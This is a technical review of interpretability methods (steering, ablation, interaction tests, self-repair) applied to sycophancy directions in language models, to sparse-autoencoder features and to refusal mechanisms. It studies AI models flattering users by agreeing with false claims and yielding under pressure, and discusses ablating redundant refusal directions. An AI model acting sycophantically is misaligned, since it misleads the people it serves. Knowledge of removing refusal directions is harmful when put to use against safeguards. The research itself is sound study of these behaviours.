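|---|---|---|
| Up | rises from near 0% | can't rise |
| Down | can't fall | falls from about 50% |

The main experiment omits the two opposite interventions, which are the informative ones. If subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction left genuine agreement at 50%, or adding the genuine-agreement direction left sycophantic agreement near zero, it would be hard to argue that the two behaviours share an axis.

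The cosines might seem to rule out a shared axis anyway, since the two directions are almost perpendicular at layer 25. But one agreement signal can produce perpendicular directions if the activations also contain a signal for whether the claim is true. Write each activation as a pair, with agreement first and truth second. The four kinds of response average as follows:

| | True claim | False claim |
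|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Model disagrees | $(-1, 1)$ | $(-1, -1)$ |

Now compute each direction as the mean of the examples with the behaviour minus the mean of all the others. Sycophantic agreement gives

$$(1,-1) - \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1,1) + (-1,1) + (-1,-1)\big] = \big(\tfrac{4}{3}, -\tfrac{4}{3}\big)$$

and genuine agreement gives $(\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3})$. The two are perpendicular, although there is only one agreement signal. If the truth signal has size $t$ instead of 1, the cosine between them is $(1 - t^2)/(1 + t^2)$. A truth signal that grows from 0.07 to 0.5 to 0.93 over the layers gives cosines of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.07, the values Vennemeyer and colleagues measured.

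Steering gives the same result. This toy model agrees with a claim whenever its agreement component is positive, and that component starts at 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. Adding the first direction raises the component by 4/3, so the model accepts false claims as well as true ones. Subtracting the second lowers it by 4/3, so the model rejects true claims as well as false ones. Both effects match the main experiment. Subtracting the first direction would also have made the model reject true claims, which would have shown that the two directions share an axis.

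This explanation fits how Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the directions. They took activations from the end of the response, after the model had written its answer. A model that can correctly compute 18 − 12 may well represent at that point that "18 − 12 = 5" is false, and the difference in means would pick up this representation whether or not it helped cause the model to agree.

The evidence is stronger for the praise direction. If praise and sycophantic agreement both came from a general drive to please the user, adding the praise direction should have raised sycophantic agreement, which started at zero and so had room to rise. It hardly changed, even though the sycophantic-agreement direction could raise it on the same kind of question.

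### What the removal test removes

Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran two tests in which they projected out the directions for other behaviours. In the first, for each behaviour and layer, they found the subspace spanned by the difference-in-means vectors from all nine datasets. They removed this subspace from the recorded activations at that layer and measured how well they could still detect each behaviour. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.

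Removing a behaviour's own subspace reduced its detection score to about chance. In later layers, removing another behaviour's subspace had little effect. In the early layers, removing either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect. These scores were computed from recorded activations, and the model did not generate any output with the subspace removed. They therefore show that the behaviours can be read out separately, but not that the model uses them separately.

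The second test measures behaviour, but it removes something else. When steering along one direction $w$, Vennemeyer and colleagues combined the subspaces of the other two behaviours at that layer, with an orthonormal basis $U$, and projected them out of the steering vector:

$$w' = w - UU^{\top}w$$

They then added $w'$ to the activations instead of $w$. Steering stayed selective, so the effect of $w$ did not come from its overlap with the other directions.

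The activations kept their components along those other directions, and later layers could still write along them, so the test is much weaker than steering one direction while ablating the others at every layer. In a chain, for example, a later layer could convert $w'$ into the genuine-agreement direction, and the test would not detect it. The toy model with one agreement signal also passes the test. Its two directions are already perpendicular, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing, and its readability scores follow the same pattern as the real scores.

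### A benchmark where both behaviours can move

Better evidence against a shared agreement axis comes from harder data. Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on the TruthfulQA part of SycophancyEval, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. In one such question, the user suggests that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. Before any steering, the model accepted false claims in 49.8% of 2,451 responses and correctly agreed with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates could rise or fall. These are the changes in percentage points after steering at layer 46:

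| Steered direction | Strength | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −32 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | +32 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | −32 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement | +32 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Praise | −32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Praise | +32 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The effects are small, even at eight times the highest steering strength used in the main experiment. An earlier version of the paper gives the sycophantic-agreement direction a selectivity of 25.7 here, the average of 4.5/0.2 and 2.9/0.1. That calculation omits the one-point minimum in the denominator, with which the ratio would be 3.7.

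The two baselines are also so far apart that equal changes in percentage points don't mean equal steering effects, so I compare the changes in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a shared axis shifted the log-odds of agreeing by the same amount for true and false claims, the shift of 0.42 that raised genuine agreement from 6.2% to 9.1% would also have raised sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to about 60%. It rose only to 50.7%. This is the paper's strongest evidence against a single axis, and it comes from one of the two experiments that the main one lacked.

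The reverse comparison is weaker. Sycophantic agreement fell from 49.8% to 45.3%, a drop of 0.18 in log-odds. The same drop would lower genuine agreement from 6.2% to about 5.2%. The measured value was 6.0%, a difference of about 19 responses.

This benchmark had no knowledge filter, so some of the sycophantic agreement may come from questions to which the model didn't know the answer. The result also comes from only one layer of one model. TruthfulQA contains no responses with praise, so Vennemeyer and colleagues took their praise direction from another dataset and couldn't confirm that it had any effect on praise here. If steering with it doesn't change the other behaviours, that may be because it has no effect at all.

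### Error margins for a missing cross-effect

A cross-effect of zero is evidence of separation only if the experiment could have detected a real one. Suppose a researcher runs $n$ prompts with steering and another $n$ without it, and a behaviour occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The 95% error margin for the difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts per condition and rates near 50%, the margin is 9.8 percentage points. A measured change of zero is therefore compatible with a true rise or fall of almost 10 points, which is as large as some of the intended effects in this literature. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 prompts per condition.

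Using the same prompts in both conditions makes the estimate much more precise, because only prompts whose outcome changes add to the uncertainty. If 5 of 200 prompts switch from agreement to disagreement under steering and 5 switch the other way, the margin of error is about 3 points instead of 10.

Prompts that resemble each other widen the margin of error. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked trivia questions and then pushed back on each answer in four different ways, such as "Are you sure?" or an appeal to expertise. In one set of 276 exchanges, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave up a correct answer 44.6% of the time. Treating the exchanges as independent would give a margin of error of 5.9 points either way. Aamir and Bin Adil instead resampled whole questions, because four exchanges share each question, and got an interval from 35.9% to 53.3%,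 or nearly 9 points either way.

With these margins, the TruthfulQA results count against a shared axis in one test but leave the other undecided. The unpaired margin for sycophantic agreement is about 2.8 points. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the genuine-agreement direction, sycophantic agreement rose by 0.9 points, with an interval of roughly −1.9 to 3.7, far below the 10 points that a shared axis predicts. The margin for genuine agreement is about 1.3 points, so the 0.2-point fall from subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction is compatible with the one-point fall that a shared axis predicts. A paired analysis might narrow that margin enough to settle the second test.

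A cross-effect that fails a significance test isn't necessarily zero. The smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, about half the size of their median significant effect. Some of the pairs they treat as having no cross-effect may therefore have a real one. To claim that a cross-effect is absent, a researcher should first decide how large an effect would matter and then show that the whole error interval lies below that size.

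### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement itself. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a user's false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. They built a difference-in-means vector for each from 1,000 labelled conversations, with equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses, and steered Gemma-3-12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the largest change in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points:

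| Vector | Gemma, factual | Gemma, opinion | Llama, factual | Llama, opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 68 | 82 | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 64 | 80 | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy are interchangeable. Their cosine is 0.84, and the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy even more than it changed factual sycophancy. In Llama, the cosine is −0.11, and Baez and colleagues describe the representations as more distinct. The opinion vector was selective there, changing opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. But the factual vector changed both behaviours by about the same amount, so the results don't show a clean double dissociation.

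One explanation is that opinion sycophancy in Llama is easier to change by any means. Ong and colleagues found that their 67 behaviours differed in this way. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steered direction alone explained only 5% to 15%. If each effect were just the strength of the vector times the responsiveness of the behaviour, the products of the diagonally opposite cells would be equal. They are nearly equal in Gemma (68 × 80 = 5,440 and 64 × 82 = 5,248) but far apart in Llama (22 × 59 = 1,298 and 11 × 19 = 209). So in Llama each vector has a specific effect on its own kind of sycophancy, even though the factual row looks unselective.

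The two models showed the same contrast in detection. On opinion examples from Gemma, a classifier trained on factual examples had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.93 for one trained on opinion examples. In Llama, the scores were 0.61 and 0.92. Wording may explain part of these results, since a classifier given only the text of the responses scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on the four datasets.

In Llama, adjusting separate vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy worked modestly better than using one combined vector. The combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many responses became unclear. With separately adjusted vectors, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%.

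### A selective effect from an unselective vector

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether a vector that reduces sycophancy also makes a model reject true statements. Llama 3 8B responded to both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats", or "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round". A model that agrees with both sides is probably deferring to the user, while one that agrees with only one side may have a stable view.

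Steering lowered the model's agreement with true statements by 20%. An ordinary evaluation that used only false statements would miss this change because of a floor effect. The model almost never agreed with statements such as "the Earth is flat", so steering couldn't lower that rate.

The vector was an ordinary difference-in-means direction from agreement to disagreement, but its effects were very uneven. It reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on true factual statements with a similar starting rate of agreement. A random direction produced a difference of only about 7 points between the two groups.

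Buchan compared the activations for sycophantic agreement with those for the other kind and found that they occupied largely distinct subspaces, more so than random divisions of the same data. Yet the vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. So one general push towards disagreement affected one behaviour about six times as much as the other. That is close to the ratio of 6.8 that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported for sycophantic agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A ratio of this size can therefore arise without a direction specific to one behaviour.

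Buchan argues that starting agreement rates can't explain the difference, since they were 93% for the sycophantic statements and 96% for the factual ones. But rates this close to 100% don't show how firmly the model agrees. If it accepts a statement in all of 20 trials, changing its answer could take a little steering or a lot. If the model agrees more firmly with the factual statements, the same amount of steering would change fewer of those answers.

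Buchan also raises the possibility that the distinction lies in a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and becomes diluted in the residual stream. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi (2026) reduced sycophancy with simple interventions on attention activations, which fits this explanation. Genadi also found limited overlap between the sycophancy direction and earlier "truthful" directions and took this as a sign of distinct mechanisms, although low overlap is weak evidence for that.

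### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Suppressing sycophancy could also stop a model from correcting its answers when it should. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open-weight models gave up a correct answer when the user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note. Depending on the model, the first rate averaged 17% to 74% and the second 54% to 64%, so both had room to change.

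Yielding and updating often moved together. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced yielding by 33 points and updating by about 50. The directions for the two behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84, and on TruthfulQA the behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their 50 most influential neurons. Ma and colleagues conclude that the behaviours share internal mechanisms.

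The training results support this better than the cosines do. Ma and colleagues computed both directions by subtracting the activation without any follow-up message from the activation with one. Both directions therefore include any effect that a follow-up message has regardless of its content, which raises their cosine. Their scores for individual neurons use the same comparison. The shared effect may be large. Aamir and Bin Adil could detect pushback perfectly from the activations, and the directions for their four kinds of pushback had cosines of 0.64 to 0.88. They attributed much of this similarity to the length and format of the prompt. Subtracting the activation with a neutral follow-up message, instead of the activation with none, would remove this source of false dependence.

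Making the two directions perpendicular before steering helped a little, raising the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, although in Llama 3.1 it fell from 2 to 1. Ma and colleagues called a setting selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved both when the note stood alone and when the user presented it as their own claim. This criterion is lenient, so some of the ten could be noise. For example, the only selective setting in Qwen3-8B left yielding unchanged and raised updating by 1.3 points.

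### Checking that there is a direction to steer

Cross-steering assumes that each vector represents its behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil tested this assumption for one behaviour, giving up a correct answer under pushback, in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They recorded the activation just before the model's second response. For each question where a model gave in to some kinds of pushback but not others, they took the difference in activations between the two groups, then averaged these differences into one direction.

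In a pilot with 52 exchanges from 13 questions, the direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81 on the same examples used to compute it. With more than 1,500 dimensions and so few examples, a difference in means can separate those examples under almost any labelling. When Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions and tested the direction on those, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

In the full experiment, Aamir and Bin Adil also shuffled the labels to see what score meaningless data would give, and they had set a minimum score of 0.70 in advance. The best scores on held-out questions were 0.58 in Qwen, barely above the threshold from shuffled labels, and 0.55 in Llama, which was below it. The same procedure detected whether the prompt contained pushback with a score of 1.00, so it could find a strong direction where one existed. Both candidates failed, and Aamir and Bin Adil did not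 run the causal test they had planned.

This doesn't contradict the scores above 0.9 that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported. They used larger models and read the activations after the response, when the text already contained the agreement they were trying to detect. Reading activations at the earlier position is a harder test, and a more relevant one for a claim about what causes the response. A vector that fails this test could still show tiny cross-effects simply because it does very little. Small cross-effects are therefore evidence of independence only if the vector clearly changes its own behaviour.

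## Intervening on both directions: additivity, redundancy and backup

Ablating or steering one direction at a time can't show how two directions combine. Take a network in which one direction carries a signal $a$, another carries a signal $b$, and both signals equal 1. The table gives the output after each ablation for three ways of combining them:

| Output | No ablation | Ablate $a$ | Ablate $b$ | Ablate both |
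|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a+b$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $\max(a,b)$, neither ablation changes anything alone, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither direction matters. With $\min(a,b)$, either ablation removes the whole output, and each direction looks solely responsible. Only with $a+b$ do the single ablations predict the joint one. The interaction measures the gap between the joint effect and that prediction:

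$$I = \Delta_{ab} - (\Delta_a + \Delta_b)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the output after the ablation named in its subscript. The interaction is −1 for the maximum, +1 for the minimum and 0 for the sum. Additivity means the interaction is zero.

Steering fails in the opposite case. If both signals start at 0, adding 1 along either direction produces the full output of $\max(a,b)$, but $\min(a,b)$ stays at 0 until both signals are present. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removing signals finds every input to an AND gate but can miss inputs to an OR gate, and that restoring signals does the reverse. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER gate.

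Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort connections in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two changed the output about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect, but this is partly by construction, because they had labelled a connection OR when the removal method failed to find it. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined components with different functions. An interaction can therefore help indicate whether two directions substitute for each other or do different jobs.

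It is unclear how often large models contain a true maximum. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares it to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, so that stopping only one child would not have saved the bottle. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. There was already evidence for backup, in which the second cause takes over only when the first is missing.

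### Why additivity doesn't count mechanisms

A network with a single mechanism can be perfectly additive. Suppose one set of weights reads $a + b$ and multiplies it by 3. With both signals at 1, the output is 6. Ablating either direction lowers it by 3, and ablating both lowers it by 6. The same holds for any linear output $y = w^{\top}x$. If two interventions change the activation by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, then

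$$w^{\top}(x + \delta_1 + \delta_2) - w^{\top}x = w^{\top}\delta_1 + w^{\top}\delta_2$$

One could cut a single direction into two arbitrary pieces, and the pieces would pass the test.

Separate contributions can also fail the additivity test, because of the floor and ceiling effects that complicate cross-steering. Suppose two directions each separately add 2 to the log-odds of refusal, which would otherwise be 0. With both present, the log-odds are 4 and the model refuses 98.2% of the time. Ablating one direction lowers the rate to 88.1%, a drop of 10 points. Ablating both lowers it to 50%, a drop of 48 points, which is more than twice the sum of the separate drops. The effects are exactly additive in log-odds, where ablating either direction causes a drop of 2 and ablating both causes a drop of 4. The directions look partly redundant in the refusal rate only because it started close to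 its ceiling.

Log-odds aren't always the right scale, however. If two mechanisms each trigger a refusal half the time, independently of each other, the model refuses 75% of requests. Ablating one mechanism lowers this to 50%, and ablating both lowers it to 0%. The effects of the two ablations add on the logarithm of the probability of *not* refusing, since each ablation doubles that probability, from 25% to 50% to 100%. They don't add on the refusal rate or its log-odds. A test of additivity therefore needs a prior assumption about how separate mechanisms would combine.

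### Steering two concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested additivity and selectivity on the same directions. They call additivity "disjointness". They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
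- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The event was explained in the recent report", for example, is passive, past, neutral and news.

The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrite each activation as a combination of relatively few of them. Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and Gemma-2-2B. They varied the correlation between two concepts, usually science and positive sentiment, from 0 to 1 by repeating some sentences more often in the autoencoders' training data. The language models stayed fixed, so the correlations could distort the features the autoencoders learned but not change the mechanisms inside the models.

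Before any steering, most features tracked only one concept, so Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they picked the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly, and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's final layer, to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

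Write $S_{ij}$ for the change in concept value $j$ when steering the feature for concept value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|} \qquad\qquad \text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}$$

Both sums leave out $i$ itself and the other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive, for example, necessarily makes it less negative. A feature has high selectivity if steering it changes little besides its own concept, and high independence if steering other features rarely changes that concept. Each table cell gives the mean score, with the best score in parentheses. "Top-K" autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and "shift" autoencoders learn from the difference between two sentences' activations.

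| Autoencoder | Correlation in its data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (basic) | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU (basic) | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
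| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean is below 1, so the unintended effects together were typically larger than the intended one. The scores are stricter than the selectivity ratio that Vennemeyer and colleagues used for sycophancy, because they divide by the sum of up to nine cross-effects instead of by the largest one. With nine cross-effects, a score of 0.3 means the average unintended effect is 37% as large as the intended one, and the selectivity ratio would be at most 2.7. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect on the scores.

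Mueller and colleagues steered two features in the same run, one for the concept they were measuring and one for an unrelated concept. They did this for science and for positive sentiment, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the feature's maximum activation, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. The $R^2$ between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and correlation in the table. The features hardly interacted, but each still changed several unrelated concepts.

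### How effects can be additive but not selective

Two directions can have additive effects on each output even if neither is selective, meaning that each affects more than one output. Suppose a network's sentiment score is $4a + 2b$ and its domain score is $a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the positions of its activation along the two directions. Adding 1 along the first direction raises sentiment by 4 and domain by 1, and adding 1 along the second raises them by 2 and 3. Adding both raises them by 6 and 4, the sums of the separate effects. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two directions doesn't establish that their mechanisms are independent.

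The example also shows why low selectivity doesn't prove that the mechanisms overlap. Adding 3 along the first direction and subtracting 1 along the second raises sentiment by 10 and leaves domain unchanged. So the network contains a selective direction for sentiment, and the original two directions were mixtures. When effects are additive, a researcher can compute such corrected directions from the table of cross-effects and test them on new sentences. If the corrected directions are selective, the low selectivity would be due to the autoencoder's features rather than the model's mechanisms.

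### What the near-perfect fit leaves open

The measurement method made additivity likely. The probe computes its scores linearly from the final layer, and the residual stream carries a vector added at an earlier layer directly there, along with any changes the vector causes in between. Mueller and colleagues trained the shift autoencoders on the final layer. If they also steered there, no layer separated the intervention from the probe, and the equation for linear outputs guarantees additivity. The ReLU and Top-K results are more informative because those features came from a middle layer, with many nonlinear steps between it and the probe.

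$R^2$ can also be close to 1 even when the directions interact at low strengths, which are the closest to the model's ordinary activations. Suppose the predicted effects at the five strengths are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the actual joint effect is half the prediction at the two lowest strengths and equal to it at the other three. $R^2$ would still be 0.996, which rounds to 1.00, because the largest effects dominate it.

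The larger limitation is that the probes measured concepts in the activations and not in generated text. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others, but steering at five times a feature's maximum takes the activations far outside the range those sentences produce. Some of the cross-effects could be probe errors, and the model might never express them in its output. Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of generated text, including one in which Gemma, steered towards science, continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. These examples show that the features can affect output, but they are too few to measure selectivity or additivity in the text.

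Picking the wrong features could also have lowered the scores, since a feature that detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. To check this, Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the probe. The effects were larger, selectivity was slightly lower, and the joint effects were still additive.

### Self-repair and the hydra effect

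Ablation can also understate a direction's importance because later layers compensate for the loss. Earlier work had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, attention heads that took over when researchers removed others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named this compensation and studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

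They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the predicted token's logit, the score the model turns into a probability. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers change in response. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt the later layers that depend on the missing output.

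Two reactions explained the difference. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual after attention layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lowered the predicted token's logit, but lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

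*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

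Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Just before computing its logits, a model divides the activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. Ablation usually shortens the activation, so the division enlarges what remains, for the same reason that ablating one direction can raise the cosine with another. Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of the repair to this rescaling, and much of the rest to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

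### Is the backup switched on or always there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second kind of repair is a fixed connection that exists before any ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their usual activation towards the activation for the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

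$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, and −1 when they carry the opposite signal. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they contributed more as the core signal weakened, in proportion to the loss. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch, although it can't exclude other smooth curves.

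A direction can follow such a line and still look dormant. If $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, it contributes nothing in an ordinary run and 1 once the core signal is gone. An ablation tests only one value of $\lambda$, so it would suggest that a backup had switched on. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of redundant refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed. Either a switch or a gradual response of this kind could explain that evidence.

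At low doses, intervening on two core neurons at once moved the later directions by more than the sum of the effects of intervening on each separately. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that the untouched core neuron still carries when only one is intervened on. Something nonlinear must also be involved, because a component that simply added the two signals would produce no excess. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task and one answer token, so it may not carry over to behaviours, such as refusal, that unfold over a whole response.

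Some compensation happens even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and the pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Doubling a layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing the update often led the next layer to write in the removed update's direction instead.

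The correction also varies by direction. The next layer completely cancelled a steering change along some directions and increased it by about 50% along others. Two directions might therefore seem to differ in importance only because the next layer corrects them differently.

### Incomplete ablation

A behaviour can also persist after ablation because the researcher removed only part of the concept. Mueller and colleagues tested how many features a probe needs to detect simple concepts such as tense. For most of their autoencoders, performance levelled off at around ten features, but for the ReLU autoencoders it was still improving between ten and fifty. These results measure how well a probe can decode the concept, but the model itself might use fewer dimensions or different ones. Still, they make it risky to assume that a single direction contains the whole concept.

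Incomplete ablation can look like redundancy. Suppose one signal has a component of 1 along each of ten perpendicular directions, and the model refuses whenever the sum of these components exceeds 4. Ablating any one direction leaves a sum of 9, and ablating any five leaves 5, so the model still refuses. Ablating a sixth leaves 4, and the model stops refusing. This is hard to distinguish from several backup mechanisms by looking only at refusals, although there is only one signal and one threshold.

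It can also make directions look independent when they are not. The ten directions all carry the same signal, but each still affects the sum when another is missing. The same may be true of the representationally independent refusal directions.

Ablating a poorly aligned vector also leaves much of the signal in place, even when that signal occupies a single dimension. The researcher would then need a better vector rather than additional ones.

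### How to tell these cases apart

The basic experiment has four conditions: no ablation, each direction ablated alone, and both ablated together. Repeating it with steering, on inputs where neither signal is present, covers the cases that ablation misses. A nonzero interaction then has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible problem | Intervention | Measurement that would reveal it |
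|---|---|---|
| Two causes, each always active and sufficient | Ablate each, then both | Only the joint ablation has an effect, and neither ablation changes the other direction's expression |
| A backup that responds to the loss | Ablate one direction while holding the other at its ordinary value | The effect is larger than when the other direction is free to change |
| Incomplete ablation | Remove larger sets of directions, with random sets of the same size as a control | A newly trained probe still finds the concept right after the ablation |
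| Rescaling of the activation | Repeat the ablation with the rescaling factor frozen | The effect grows |
| Correction by the next layer | Steer at several layers and strengths | The added component shrinks one or two layers later |
| A saturating output | Use inputs with intermediate rates of the behaviour | The interaction disappears on a suitable scale |

Holding one direction at its ordinary value while ablating the other separates backup from simultaneous redundancy. Suppose $u$ contributes 1 to an output and $v$ contributes 0.5, but $v$ rises to 1.2 when $u$ is missing. Ablating $u$ then lowers the output by only 0.3. With $v$ held at 0.5, the same ablation lowers it by 1, and the difference of 0.7 is the amount of compensation. In a simultaneously redundant case such as $\max(a, b)$, holding $b$ at 1 makes no difference, because $b$ doesn't change when $a$ is ablated. However, forcing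 a value into the network can open pathways that are dormant in ordinary use.

The layer at which a concept reappears helps distinguish incomplete ablation from repair. If a newly trained probe can still decode the concept from the ablated activation, the ablation missed part of it. If the probe fails there but succeeds a few layers later, the later layers have rebuilt the concept from other information, possibly from other tokens. The probe has to be new because the old one may depend on the removed direction.

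It also helps to compare ablating a direction at one layer with ablating it at every later layer. If the behaviour survives the first ablation but not the second, later layers were probably writing the direction back. If it survives both, the signal must be reaching the output along another direction. Ablating the two directions under study together then shows whether the second one carries that signal.

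Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing a component's output with zero, because this changes the length of the activation most. Replacing it with the component's output on another input changes the length less. For a single direction, the equivalent is to set the projection to its average over ordinary prompts instead of to zero. This keeps the activation closer to its usual range and preserves any constant part of the signal that later layers depend on.

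Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a single effect, because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With 200 prompts per condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 points for a single effect and 13.9 for an interaction. A test of additivity on refusal rates could therefore miss a true interaction of more than 10 points. A researcher can narrow the margin by reusing the same prompts and by measuring a continuous score, such as the log-odds of a refusal, instead of counting refusals.

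## Interchange interventions: swapping one direction between inputs

An interchange intervention sets the component along a direction to the value it takes on another input, unlike ablation or steering. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records part of an activation, then runs it on a base input and replaces the same part with the recorded one. Later layers compute the output from the mixed activation. Many papers call this procedure activation patching.

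A researcher can swap a whole activation or only its component along one direction. For a unit vector $v$, a base activation $x_b$ and a source activation $x_s$, the one-direction swap is

$$x_b' = x_b + (v^{\top}x_s - v^{\top}x_b)\,v$$

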